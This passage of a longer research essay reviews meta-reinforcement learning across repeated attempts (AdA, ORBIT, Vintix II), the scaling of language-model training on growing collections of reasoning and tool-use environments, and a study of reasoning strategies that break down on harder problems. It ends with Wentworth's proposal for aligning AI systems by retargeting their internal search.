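In the graph problems, the input included every connection. An agent in an unfamiliar building doesn't have this information and must walk down a corridor to find out where it leads. Some researchers therefore train agents on repeated attempts at the same task, so that the agents learn to use early attempts to gather information for later ones.

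DeepMind's AdA (2023) and ORBIT (February 2026), a method for training language models, both produced agents that got better from one attempt to the next on tasks they hadn't trained on. Vintix II (April 2026), which trained on 209 control tasks, coped well with changed conditions but failed at most new skills. None of these projects shows how much adding more task families would help.

### Why an early failure can be worthwhile

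In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts each attempt, or episode, with no record of earlier ones and is trained to do well on that attempt alone. In meta-reinforcement learning across episodes, the environment resets after each attempt but the task stays the same, so a maze keeps its layout. The agent keeps a history of everything it saw and did in earlier attempts, and it is trained to maximize its total reward over all of them. Unlike in DiscoRL, which changes an agent's weights as it plays, the weights here stay fixed during testing, so any improvement between attempts has to come from the history.

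Suppose an agent gets three attempts at a room with three doors. The middle door always gives 0.6 points. One side door gives 1 point and the other gives nothing, but the agent isn't told which is which. A side door gives 0.5 points on average, so an agent with a single attempt should take the middle door. With three attempts, it should open a side door first, because the result shows which side door to choose on the other two attempts.

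In-context regret measures how much an agent loses by having to find things out. It is the total gap between the agent's score and that of a player who knew the task from the start:

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V_k\big)$$

Here K is the number of attempts, V* is the best possible average score for the task, and V_k is the agent's average score on attempt k. In the room, V* is 1.

| Strategy | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Regret |
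|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the middle door | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Test a side door, then use the result | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always go left, when left pays in 90% of rooms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Always go left, when left pays in 50% of rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In rooms where going left is usually rewarded, the agent that always goes left has the lowest regret because it starts with a better guess, even though it never uses its history. In rooms where that guess is no better than chance, its regret is three times that of the agent that tests a door. Low regret on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to explore, and the change in its score between attempts is more informative.

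*MAGE* (2026), which trains language models to adapt to opponents in games, instead bases the reward only on the final attempt. The agent can explore in earlier attempts without losing reward, but it has no reason to use what it has learned until then. In the room, it could waste its second attempt without penalty. This is fine if early attempts are only practice, but not if performance on each one matters.

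### AdA's 25 billion tasks

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional environment called XLand. Each task combines a world, which sets the terrain and objects, with a game, which sets the goal and the rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two are brought close together. Many tasks hide some of the rules, so the agent has to experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA trained with up to six attempts per task.

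AdA's score improved with extra attempts on more than 80 percent of 1,000 test tasks. On the first attempt, it did about as well as a similar agent trained only on single attempts. Training across attempts had therefore taught AdA to improve over repeated attempts but had little effect on how well it did on the first.

The team compared training AdA on a pool of 200 million tasks with training it on 25 billion. AdA scored higher with the larger pool, especially on the tasks that were hardest for it, and the larger of two models gained more. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The 125-fold increase in tasks therefore overstates the added variety, since the number of games grew only tenfold.

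Larger models also did better, and gained most when they had more attempts. Results lay close to a power law as the transformer part of the network grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters. This fits the scale reading, but a 44-fold range is too narrow to rule out a ceiling. Design also mattered. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, and adding attention, which let it look up stored memories, recovered most of the transformer's advantage. AdA also learned much more from tasks selected at the edge of its ability than from tasks picked at random.

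The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were new variants of a known family. People wrote another 30 tasks, which called for a wide range of behavior but still used XLand's objects and rules. AdA improved on these about as quickly as human players did. One task that people could solve but AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Even a pool of 25 billion tasks can evidently contain too little practice at a particular skill.

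### ORBIT's five training games

AdA began training with random weights, whereas more recent projects start with a language model. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduced LaMer, a method that rewards a language model across attempts. The resulting agents succeeded more often and behaved in more varied ways than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. EPFL, the team's university, lists the test environments as Sokoban, Minesweeper, a simulated online shop and household chores described in text. The team also tested LaMer on harder and altered tasks.

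ORBIT went further by testing models on games that were not in their training. It trained Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and Rock-Paper-Scissors, then tested them on Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the model sees only the four squares next to it. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it is told how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code.

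The table shows how often the version with 8 billion parameters succeeded on its third attempt. The ordinary reinforcement learning baseline used the same five games but rewarded each attempt separately.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3 | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt on both games. The baseline did slightly better than the original model in early attempts, then leveled off or got worse. On Mastermind, the baseline finished below the original model.

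Mastermind is partly familiar, because ORBIT's training included Wordle, which also requires finding a hidden sequence from clues about position. The baseline was also trained on Wordle, so the resemblance can't explain ORBIT's lead. But only ORBIT's training put a record of earlier attempts in the input, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training with that record from the effect of the reward.

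The researchers also trained versions with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded more often, with the biggest gains on the third attempt. Gains on the first attempt were modest, and the largest model sometimes did worse there. The researchers suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information, as the best strategy in the three-door room does, though a small drop could also be noise.

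The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, running with high reasoning effort. But for the size comparison, the researchers reported the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt at the two test games, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use. The largest model appears only in the experiments on size, so its match with GPT-5.2 probably benefited from this selection.

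### What five games can and can't explain

ORBIT's scaling experiment varied the size of the model but kept the number of games at five. It therefore shows how E(N), the error on held-out families after training on N tasks, changes with model size when the set of training families is fixed. The researchers suggest a larger and more varied set of games as a next step.

The model had also encountered variety outside the five games. Before ORBIT, Qwen3 had learned from an enormous amount of text, which very likely included explanations of mazes, Mastermind and how to learn from mistakes. The extra training was brief, with 100 updates on 64 sequences of play each, or 6,400 sequences. It may mainly have taught the model to use abilities it already had. The prompt also told the model to use information from earlier attempts, but not how.

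ORBIT therefore doesn't show that five games are enough to teach exploration from nothing, or that all five were necessary. Researchers could test whether the number of games matters by training copies of the same model on one, five and 25 games, with the same total amount of play, then comparing how much each copy improves across attempts on held-out games. If one game worked as well as 25, the variety that mattered would have come from the text the model was originally trained on.

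A later project, *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), also found transfer after fairly narrow training. It trained a model to draw lessons from past experience that would help with other tasks. After training on some types of task, the model improved on types it hadn't seen, and in some cases on a different benchmark. The project started with a language model, so its results don't separate the two sources of variety either.

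### How Vintix II learns from examples

In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter transformer on control tasks from ten areas, including robot arms, driving and heating systems. The model has no language pretraining, so its breadth comes from these tasks. Like a language model, it learns from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, not from rewards for its own attempts.

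The first Vintix used a method called Algorithm Distillation, which imitates learning histories. Researchers record another agent as it improves at a task, then train a transformer to predict what that agent did next. To predict well over a long record, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement. Vintix II instead predicts what a skilled demonstrator would do. With p_θ for the probability the model gives to an action, the two training targets are

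$$\max_\theta\ \log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1},s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\ \log p_\theta(a^{\star}\mid D,s)$$

On the left, a_t is the action the improving agent actually took in situation s_t, and h_{t−1} is its history up to then. On the right, a* is the demonstrator's action in situation s, and D is a shuffled set of earlier steps from the same task. To produce D, the researchers added varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions, so the set includes bad play as well as good. (Vintix II replaces the log-probability with a related objective that suits continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints.)

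This method can produce exploration without any reward for exploring. If D contains little information about the task, the demonstrator's action could be any of several, and the model assigns some probability to each. When the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, it acts as if the task were one of the possible ones, and the result helps narrow the possibilities. Statisticians call this posterior sampling. Polubarov and colleagues found that the model's predictions narrowed as they gave it more examples.

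But posterior sampling can miss useful experiments. In the three-door room, it would try a side door, which is a good first move. Suppose, though, that the room had a sign that took some time to read and revealed which door gives the reward. A demonstrator who already knew the right door would never read the sign, so a model that predicts demonstrators' actions wouldn't learn to read it either. Rewarding an agent across attempts, as ORBIT does, can teach it to read the sign.

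### Which kinds of novelty defeat Vintix II

Polubarov and colleagues tested the model on 46 held-out tasks, first with an empty history and then with 2,500 steps of demonstrations. They scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and the demonstrator gets 1, which means a negative score is worse than random. The table shows the range of scores in each area, excluding one two-handed task that the model couldn't attempt.

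| Held-out tasks | What is new | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control (5) | A setting beyond the training range | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Driving (4) | Road layouts | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Energy use in homes (4) | Months of the year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heating and cooling (11) | Weather | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Aircraft, cables and a wave equation (3) | The system to control | −4.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
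| Physics puzzles (6) | Machines and obstacles | 0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Robot arm (5) | The job | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Humanoid body (3) | Poses and movements | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Two robot hands (4) | The job | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

The model did best when the task was familiar and only its conditions changed. It kept full scores on 10 of 11 simulated bodies after the researchers altered gravity and drag. However, it may not have needed to adapt, because a good walking controller might work just as well when gravity is 10 percent stronger. These scores could therefore reflect a good starting guess.

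New skills were much harder. The two-handed robot matched its demonstrator at closing a door inward, which it had trained on, but did worse than random actions at closing one outward. The humanoid's failures are weaker evidence of poor generalization because, without demonstrations, it also scored 0.5 or less on eight of its 12 training tasks.

The robot arm gives the clearest evidence about exploration. Demonstrations raised its score from 0.2 to 0.9 at unlocking a door and from 0.1 to 1.0 at inserting its hand into an opening. The model could evidently do both jobs, but it couldn't work out what to do from its own attempts. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains limited, and cite studies arguing that adapting to this set of new jobs is unrealistic without extra information. Locking a door was easier, and the model scored 0.6 without demonstrations and 1.0 with them.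 It scored zero on the remaining two jobs, picking an object from a bin and closing a box, even with demonstrations.

With demonstrations, Vintix II beat the first Vintix by 63 percentage points on the held-out robot-arm tasks and by 17 points on the two-handed ones. The new training target could explain the gain, but so could the training data, which was 3.2 times as large. If the extra data explains it, adding more should help further, since Vintix II had less than one step of data per parameter, while language models do best with about 20 words or word fragments per parameter.

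Vintix II couldn't attempt a task in which one hand passes an object to the other, so the researchers recorded a score of zero. The model has separate input and output networks for each format of sensors and controls, and none of its training tasks shared this task's format. To attempt it, the model would need training tasks in that format or a design that accepts any format, not just more tasks in the existing formats.

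### A way of exploring or a better starting guess

ORBIT's result on Mastermind can't come from a better starting guess alone. ORBIT reached 59 percent on its third attempt, while a player who ignored earlier attempts could solve at most 57 of the 120 possible codes in three guesses, or 47.5 percent. The first guess is right for one code. If it is wrong, there are eight possible replies. Three of these leave 6, 3 and 2 codes, and at best the player solves all 11. For each of the other five, the second guess can get at most nine different replies, and the player can solve only one code per reply. That adds at most 45 codes, which brings the total to 57.

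ORBIT's 8-billion-parameter model must have used its history, but not very well. By the third attempt, a careful player has had replies to six guesses, enough to identify any of the 120 codes, yet the model still failed 41 percent of the time.

The evidence from Maze is weaker. After failing the first attempt, the original model visited 1.6 new squares on its second, compared with 4.1 for the baseline and 4.7 for ORBIT. Most of the extra exploration therefore appeared even when training rewarded each attempt separately. The success rate rose by 33 percentage points with ORBIT and by 23 with the baseline. That 10-point difference is a little over twice the standard error for 256 mazes, and the standard error doesn't account for differences between training runs.

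Researchers could test how much an agent relies on its history by replacing its record of earlier attempts with one from a different maze before the third attempt. The agent should do much worse if it relies on the record, and about as well as before if it mostly relies on a good starting guess. The same test would show whether Vintix II adapts to stronger gravity or has a controller that works without adapting.

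AdA and ORBIT show that training can produce a procedure that uses early attempts to do better on later ones, and that it can work on tasks outside the training set. How far it extends is less certain, because AdA's test tasks all took place in XLand and ORBIT started with a model that already knew a great deal. ORBIT's result on Mastermind also somewhat supports the ceiling reading, since a new training method fixed much of a failure without adding any games. But ordinary reinforcement learning on hundreds of games, instead of five, might have done the same.

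## Language models trained on growing collections of reasoning environments

ORBIT trained every model on the same five games, so it couldn't show how much a larger set would help. Other researchers have varied the size of the set, training language models on one to about 2,000 sources of automatically graded problems. These experiments are the closest public equivalent to how leading AI companies train reasoning models, though they use much smaller models.

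Performance on unfamiliar problems kept improving as the collections grew, and none of the curves clearly levels off. But in November 2026, researchers described a failure that training on more problems of the same kind didn't fix, though training on a different kind partly did.

### Sorting lists that get longer

A verifiable environment consists of a program that generates problems, a template that turns each one into text, and a program that checks the answer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 of them by hand, including ones for Sudoku, integrals and puzzles adapted from programming contests. The model has to work out each answer in writing, without running code, because the purpose is to practice reasoning.

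In the sorting environment, the generator produces a random list of numbers, and the template puts the list in a prompt with an instruction to sort it in ascending order. The checker sorts the list and compares the result with the model's answer. If x of the N numbers are in the right place, the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$, so an answer with two of ten numbers swapped gets only 0.11. Some checkers can verify an answer without solving the problem. For integrals, the generator creates a function and gives the model its derivative, and the checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative.

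Each environment has a difficulty level d. In sorting, the list has about $3\times1.1^d$ numbers, which is three at level 0, eight at level 10 and 20 at level 20. Training starts at level 0. The next level opens once the model gets at least 90 percent of its attempts right at the hardest open level. Only the four hardest open levels stay in use, so a model that has reached level 20 practices on lists of about 15 to 20 numbers.

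This matters because the training method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce when all 16 earn the same reward. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the difficulty between levels 0 and 1, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. When they fixed it between 0 and 100, too few problems were at a useful level. Adaptive difficulty beat both, on the training environment and on held-out ones. It also suits large collections, because models progress at different speeds in different environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the hardest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

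### From one environment to 256

To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each collection contained all the smaller ones. The first contained only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

The training setup was the same for every collection, so a larger collection meant the same amount of training with fewer problems from each environment. The small collections weren't short of data, since a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

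The team trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and tested them on 2,500 problems from the held-out environments. Accuracy improved consistently for all four as the collection grew. This is close to a direct measurement of E(N), with N counting families instead of variants.

Zeng and colleagues plotted the accuracies without fitting a curve, and four collection sizes would provide little evidence about a ceiling anyway. The formula for E(N) has three unknown numbers, so four measurements leave only one to check the fit. The first two increases in collection size are fourfold and the last is sixteenfold, so the last gain in accuracy could look large even if the curve had begun to flatten. Testing a collection of 64 environments, or one of several thousand, would have helped.

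Part of the improvement may also come from larger training sets containing tasks more similar to the test tasks. The held-out environments include finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network), while the 256 training environments include counting minimum spanning trees. One version of the Countdown number puzzle is in the test and another is in training. When researchers split a collection at random, a larger training set is more likely to contain an environment similar to each test environment. They could check how much this matters by measuring the gain separately on held-out environments that don't closely resemble any training environment.

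The same people also designed all 400 environments, which had similar instructions and the same range of rewards. In Chollet's terms, the held-out problems were new to the models but not to the developers.

### New environments against more of the old training

The results on outside benchmarks don't have this weakness. Zeng and colleagues started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already received more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems and was no longer improving much. They trained it on all 400 environments and tested it on six benchmarks, four in mathematics, one in programming and one in logical reasoning.

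| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 adaptive environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 |
| More of the original training | 3,600 | 0.49 |

So the environments produced about seven times the gain with less than a third of the compute. They weren't designed to resemble the benchmarks, so this is real transfer, although a gain of 3.37 points is modest.

The comparison exaggerates the value of variety, because the model had already learned most of what the original problems could teach it. Any good set of new problems might have beaten them. A second experiment is fairer because it started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compared training on the 400 environments with training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult math problems. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the environments scored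 about two points higher on average. Its lead was clearest outside mathematics, as expected, since DeepMath-103K contains only math problems. Only the environments had adaptive difficulty, so the two-point lead doesn't measure the effect of variety alone.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The model did better at mathematics after training on the synthetic problems, though neither set was about mathematics. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimization problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for a model trained on three kinds. The first model had less than a third as much data for each kind, so variety seems to have made up for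 the smaller amount, but a difference of 0.6 points could easily be noise.

### What counts as a new environment

Researchers use "environment" to mean very different things, which makes their curves hard to compare. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of growth in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. Trajectory scaling adds more recorded attempts at existing tasks. Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules. Environment scaling changes the rules, such as which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets.

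For an agent that books travel, making more attempts to book the same flight would be trajectory scaling, and adding a request to book a hotel would be task scaling. A booking system with different tools, where reservations expire after ten minutes, would be a new environment.

New code doesn't always mean new rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the difference between environments E and E′ by what an agent could notice:

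$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi}\,D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here π is a way of acting, $z_{1:H}$ is the record of actions, observations and feedback over H steps, and D measures how much the two environments' distributions of records differ. The formula gives the largest difference over all ways of acting (strictly, sup is the least upper bound). If the result is zero, the agent can't tell the environments apart however it acts, so adding the second gives it nothing new to adapt to.

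By these definitions, RLVE arguably scales the number of tasks. Sorting and Sudoku are different problems, but the model always reads a question, writes one answer and gets a score. RLVE's curve therefore provides a lot of evidence about training on new kinds of problem but very little about new kinds of interaction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on tasks in one environment can't be expected to prepare an agent for a change in the rules, because the training never rewards the agent for adapting to one. They accept that an agent whose tools will never change may need only more tasks. Their position paper argues for varying the rules but doesn't measure how much this helps.

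### Tool-use environments

The environments in *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) do differ in their rules. Each is a small simulated service with its own database and tools, in areas such as finance, travel and office work. AI agents search for real services to copy, then write, test and repair the code. They built 85 environments with 842 tools in total.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, then tested them on conversations that require tool use over several turns. More environments helped at every model size, but going from 75 to 85 added less than going from 50 to 75. They suggest that the later environments may have repeated tool logic the models had already seen.

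A simpler explanation for the smaller second gain is that the second step added only ten environments, while the first added 25. If every environment were equally useful, the second gain would be 40 percent of the first. If performance rose by the same amount with each doubling of the number of environments, the second gain would be about 31 percent of the first, because going from 75 to 85 environments is a 13 percent increase, while going from 50 to 75 is a 50 percent increase. A smaller second gain would therefore be expected even if performance had no ceiling. The experiment also covers less than one doubling, which is far too little to find a ceiling if there is one.

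Comparing projects by the number of environments is even less reliable. The table compares Qwen3-8B's results on the same multi-turn test after training by EnvFactory and by two similar projects, EnvScaler and AWM.

| Training | Environments | Training tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3 | | | 41.25 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 49.00 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 51.88 |
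| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 42.25 |

The project with the most environments gained the least. The three projects also differ in training method and in the quality of their environments, so this doesn't show that more environments are harmful. In EnvFactory, over two thirds of the gain came from imitating recorded conversations before reinforcement learning began.

*Agent-World* (2026) covers a much wider range, with collections of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and about 2,000 tool-use environments. The average score across four areas rose from 18.4 percent without this training to 38.5 percent with the largest collection. Gains continued between 500 and 2,000 environments but shrank. This hints that the curve is flattening, since 38.5 percent is far from the maximum score, but gains would also shrink under a pure power law.

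### Curves fitted to the number of environments

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, credits RLVE with a scaling law across 400 environments, but that experiment stopped at 256 and involved no fitted formula. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did fit one. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted

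$$L=L_\infty+K D^{-\alpha}$$

where D is the amount of one kind of training data and α is how quickly the loss falls as D grows. This has the same form as E(N), with $L_\infty$ as the part of the loss that more data of that kind wouldn't remove.

They varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts at each task separately, each over a 32-fold range. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject they tried. When they varied environments or tasks, total training stayed almost the same, so the improvement came from variety.

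He and colleagues then divided "environments" more finely. A new world is a different code repository, app or website. A structural variant keeps the world but changes how the agent interacts with it, for example by clearing a Python session's variables between commands. The last column of the table, calculated from the exponents, gives the growth needed to halve the part of the loss above $L_\infty$.

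| What grows | α | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 5 times |
| Structural variants | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 550 times |

The larger multiples are only illustrative because they lie near or beyond the edge of the tested range, and He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their values. The mathematics and programming tests had only one world, a Python server, so their environment exponent of 0.41 describes structural variants. It is well above the 0.28 in the table. When the team, as a check, also counted environments that differed only in content, such as a new issue in the same code repository, the exponent fell to 0.07.

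These results support Zhang and colleagues' distinction, since new environments helped much more than new tasks. The benefit of adding one kind of data also depends on the others. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A laboratory that kept writing new tasks for a handful of environments would see performance level off and could mistake this for a limit of the model. Someone who kept adding linear functions from inside a narrow cap could make the same mistake.

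The fitted floor isn't evidence for the ceiling reading either, because He and colleagues kept the model's size fixed along each curve, and a larger model might have a lower floor. Larger models seemed to benefit slightly more from extra environments, with an α of 0.38 at 4 billion parameters and 0.43 at 14 billion, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Such curves may also fail to hold far beyond the data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted curves for performance against compute and checked them with 10 to 100 times more compute. In Craftax, a survival game, the fitted laws were accurate, but the best achievable performance didn't follow a single law throughout training. The paper argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. It studied compute rather than the number of environments, but extending a curve from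 32-fold to a thousandfold carries a similar risk.

### A good strategy that disappears on harder problems

A rising training score may not show whether the model has learned a method that will work on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, examined the methods a model used. They gave a language model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, showed it an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce that output.

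Suppose the function replaces each digit with its difference from the next one, and the last digit with its difference from the first. To get the output 22, the two input digits must differ by 2. A model can choose 5 for the first digit and work out that the second is 3 or 7. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess complete strings and check each one, which is impractical for long strings because ten digits can form 10 billion of them.

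They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions for which several inputs give the same output. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs for each. On six held-out functions of the same kind, it reached about 90 percent accuracy and used derivation 85 percent of the time. (Another language model labeled the strategies and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 answers.)

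Pang and Wang then made the problems harder while keeping the same format. When the model had to find three to six inputs, accuracy stayed above 80 percent. On three harder sets, with outputs of up to ten digits or functions that changed the length of the string, the model used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6 percent on the length-changing functions. In most failures, the model guessed strings until it ran out of space.

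Here the model had learned a suitable method and used it reliably on familiar problems, but mostly stopped using it when the problems changed. In the graph-search experiments, by contrast, small transformers often never learned to search large graphs.

Some evidence suggests that the model chose a strategy too early. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activity. The classifier did better than chance before the model had written any reasoning, even after they accounted for which function the model was working on.

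### What brought the strategy back

Pang and Wang's most effective remedy was to replace half the training problems with ones where each output has exactly one possible input, so the model had to give only one answer. These problems looked less relevant to the test, which asked for several answers, and according to the researchers' analysis they weren't inherently harder.

Across three runs, average derivation on the length-changing functions rose from 48 to 93 percent, and accuracy rose from 5 to 22 percent. The training had restored the strategy, but the model still usually got the answer wrong, often because of arithmetic mistakes.

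The explanation they propose is about which steps earn credit. The model gets a reward only for its final answer, but they show that, on average, training reinforces each step according to how much it changed the chance of success:

$$A_t=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t)$$

Here $p(s_t)$ is the chance of eventually succeeding from the point reached at step t. Deriving a digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining strings, whereas rejecting a guess rules out only one. Guessing succeeds fairly often and earns some reward when many inputs are correct, but it earns almost none when only one of the 100,000 five-digit strings is correct. Training therefore favors derivation more strongly in the second case.

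Two other changes increased the use of derivation, which fits this explanation. Pang and Wang cut the space for each answer from about 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 5,000, which left less room for guessing. Separately, they added restrictions on which digits could appear. Neither change matched the overall accuracy of the mixed training.

The model did not recover its strategy when the researchers doubled the number of functions but used only functions with several correct inputs. For the scale reading, this means the number of training families matters less than whether some of them reward the missing skill, much as two-level trees taught an agent a step that one-level trees couldn't. The shorter answers slightly favor the ceiling reading, because they involved a change to the training method but no new kind of problem.

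The model was most accurate when trained on an equal mixture of single-answer and multiple-answer problems. With three single-answer problems for every multiple-answer one, it used derivation most often, but it made more mistakes in carrying it out and sometimes gave too few answers. The equal mixture also raised the average on six math benchmarks from 35.1 percent for the original model to 39.8 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for training without single-answer problems. Some of these benchmarks are tiny, however. One contest has 30 problems, so its improvement from 3.3 to 10 percent means two more correct answers.

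All the main results come from one base model. Pang and Wang left out Llama-3.1-8B because it was too weak to learn the original task, and Qwen3-4B because it reached 97.8 percent on that task after 20 training steps. A stronger model might keep its strategy on the harder problems without special training. RLVE's adaptive difficulty might also help, because guessing would become less and less worthwhile as the strings got longer. Researchers could test this by increasing the length during training and checking whether the model still uses derivation on strings longer than any it has trained on.

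## What each reading predicts for frontier systems

Most of the models that researchers trained on growing collections of environments had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier systems, the most capable AI systems, are much larger. The companies that build them don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't plot E(N) for them. Each reading still predicts what these systems will be able to do as their training gets broader.

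By late 2026, AI systems had solved both famous open problems in mathematics and puzzle games designed to be unfamiliar. These successes rule out a low limit on what such systems can do, but they don't show that broad training has produced general learned search, because much of the searching may have happened outside the trained network.

### Predictions that could fail

| Matter | Scale reading | Ceiling reading |
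|---|---|---|
| Domains with no training environments | Errors keep falling as companies add environments elsewhere | Errors level off until someone changes the architecture or training method |
| Longer lookahead | Models search further past their training range as that range grows | The margin past the training range stays small |
| Open-ended work | It keeps improving as training on checkable work gets broader | It levels off while checkable work improves |
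| Search inside the network | One procedure serves many domains and accepts new goals | Separate routines serve separate domains |

To test transfer, a company could keep one domain, such as running a warehouse, out of its training environments for several generations of models, and track whether the error on warehouse tasks levels off as the number of other environments grows. It would have to keep the architecture and training method fixed, which is unlikely in a competitive industry. The models' ordinary training text would also have covered warehouses, so even a good result wouldn't show that they had learned the domain from scratch.

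Lookahead is harder to interpret because, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a model can get further just by making fewer mistakes. Cutting its error rate from 0.7 to 0.07 percent per step would raise the length of problem it completes half the time from about 100 steps to about 1,000, with no change in its method. A better measure is how much longer a problem it can solve than the longest in its training.

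Checkable work is anything a program can grade, such as a proof or code that comes with tests. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research question, requires human judgment and can't easily be graded automatically, so for many models it is close to a held-out family. A widening gap between success rates on the two kinds of work wouldn't be enough to support the ceiling reading. If success on checkable tasks rose from 40 to 90 percent and success on open-ended tasks rose from 10 to 30 percent, the gap would double even though open-ended success had tripled. The readings differ in whether they predict that success on open-ended tasks will keep rising.

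The scale reading, as defined, concerns only errors, so it does not predict a single internal procedure. A network with thousands of specialized routines could also reach a very low error. The prediction of a single procedure comes from the argument that varied training selects for compact, general methods. If researchers looked carefully and found only specialized routines, that would count against this argument, but the scale reading could still be true.

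### Why Wentworth wants to find the search

Wentworth has a practical reason to care about the network's internals. To solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, developers have to specify the right goal and make sure that training doesn't leave the system pursuing a different one. Wentworth's proposal, retargeting the search, would remove the second part of the problem.

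Developers would first train a capable system without worrying much about its goal. They would then use interpretability tools, which analyze a network's internal activity, to find its search procedure and where it represents the search's target. Finally, they would overwrite that representation with the goal they want, such as doing what the user intends.

Planning a large task involves planning smaller ones, so the developers would have to change only the goal of the outermost search. For example, a system organizing a conference might search for a venue and then for a caterer. Changing the overall goal should change those smaller searches automatically, but giving the caterer search the new overall goal would break the system.

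One objection is that comparing plans may contribute very little of the optimization. Suppose there are 10 to the power 100 possible plans, and the system generates ten and picks the best. Narrowing the possibilities to ten takes about 329 bits of optimization, while choosing among the ten adds only 3.3. If the plan generator is still tuned to the old goal, comparing plans by a new goal will only select the best of ten plans generated for the old one.

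Wentworth replies that a general search makes its own heuristics for each goal, or draws on a library of heuristics that depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. People seem to have something like this general search. An employer can ask the same person to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas and moderate an online debate. But Wentworth admits that most people act on habit most of the time and rarely use this ability. A network could likewise have a real search but rarely use it, and retargeting the search wouldn't change the habits that produce the rest of its behavior.

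The proposal therefore requires a search that does most of the system's planning and stores its goal separately from its heuristics. A system could plan well without such a search, and none of the behavioral tests in the table can show whether it has one.

### More environments, or a better way to learn from each

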